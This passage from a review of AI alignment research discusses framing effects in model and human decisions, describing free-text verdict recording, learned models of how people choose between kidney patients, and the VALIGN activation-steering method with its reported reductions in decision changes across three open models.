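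Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in free text and have a second model record which side it took. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never assigned the same answer to opposite sides. The recorded verdicts also correlated well with the numerical ratings (a median of 0.87 across configurations). Free text avoids the influence of "yes", "no" and the printed options, but it would not remove the effect of wording in the story itself, such as describing 400 deaths instead of 200 survivors.

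The experiment included no human participants. People can't answer dozens of versions afresh, though an experimenter could give each combination of question, label and order to a different group. Free text may suit people too, but "approve" and "oppose" may not be opposites for them. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not admirable might neither approve of it nor oppose it, and the formula would record that moderate view as a bias towards "no".

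### Modelling how people decide

The methods so far add a correction to an ordinary model of choice. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) instead try to learn the steps by which a person decides, using choices between kidney patients. In the first step, the person simplifies or transforms each feature, for example by considering only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. The second step combines the results, perhaps by counting the features that favour each patient or by using the Bradley–Terry formula.

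The method learns the first step separately for each person, so it can distinguish someone who ignores a feature from someone who gives it less weight as its value increases. On simulated and real kidney decisions, it predicted choices as well as or better than earlier models, and its rules are easier to inspect than a neural network. This could help a designer ask people whether they endorse the rule they seem to follow.

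The theory's first axiom is that the order of the two options has no effect on the choice. Cousins and colleagues defend their axioms partly as a description of how people decide and partly as a standard for how they should. This axiom is a reasonable standard, but as a description it leaves the model no way to represent a habit of favouring the patient on the left. The habit would show up as noise or, if some feature appeared more often on the left, as a false preference for that feature.

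The same structure could include framing if the first step took the wording as an input. A rule might treat "400 will die" as a loss and "200 will be saved" as a gain, as prospect theory does. The designer would still have to decide whether that rule is part of the person's values. Someone who ignores the number of dependents may be taking a shortcut they would regret, or may believe on reflection that the number shouldn't matter, and their choices would look the same in either case.

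### Steering a model away from framing

Developers can also try to make an AI system's own decisions less sensitive to framing. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote the scenarios to emphasise particular values, short-term or long-term consequences, or vivid details, slanting each version towards the option the model had originally rejected. They then measured how often the model changed its decision.

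The tests used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Llama 3.1 changed 28.6% of its decisions on average. Much of this was ordinary instability, since plain paraphrases changed roughly 20%. Emphasising values changed clearly more decisions than paraphrasing did (39.9% against 18.0%), but adding vivid details did not (17.4% against 18.5%).

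Telling the models to evaluate the options objectively raised the rate of change to between 51% and 53% in all three, about what independent coin tosses would produce. This suggests that the instruction disrupted the models' answers in general, rather than just making them more responsive to frames. Asking for reasons before the decision also increased the changes.

Hwang and colleagues' own method, VALIGN, works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. It has three parts:

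- An instruction tells the model to step back from urgency and emotion and rely on its core values.
- The method adds a direction in the activations that it derives from the model's description of its own values.
- It removes four directions along which the activations change most when the time frame or the vividness changes.

VALIGN alters the activations each time the model answers and does not retrain it. The table shows the share of decisions that changed under the rewritten versions.

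| Model | Unmodified | With VALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% |

The parts depend on one another, so a developer could not adopt just one and expect a share of the benefit. When Hwang and colleagues left out the removal step for Llama, changes in the time frame altered 45.6% of its decisions, compared with 30.2% in the unmodified model.

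Some of the remaining changes may also be reasonable. In one example, they changed a post "with harmful ideology" to either a post that is unsafe for people or a contested idea that opens a debate. They regard the facts as the same, but a reader could fairly take the last description to mean a less dangerous post. And because VALIGN takes its values from the model, it would make a model with bad values more consistent without improving its values. The rate of change doesn't measure either problem, since a model that ignored every detail of the story would score zero, the best possible result. A better test would also alter details that ought to matter, as Sauter and Schirmer did, and check that the model still responds to them.
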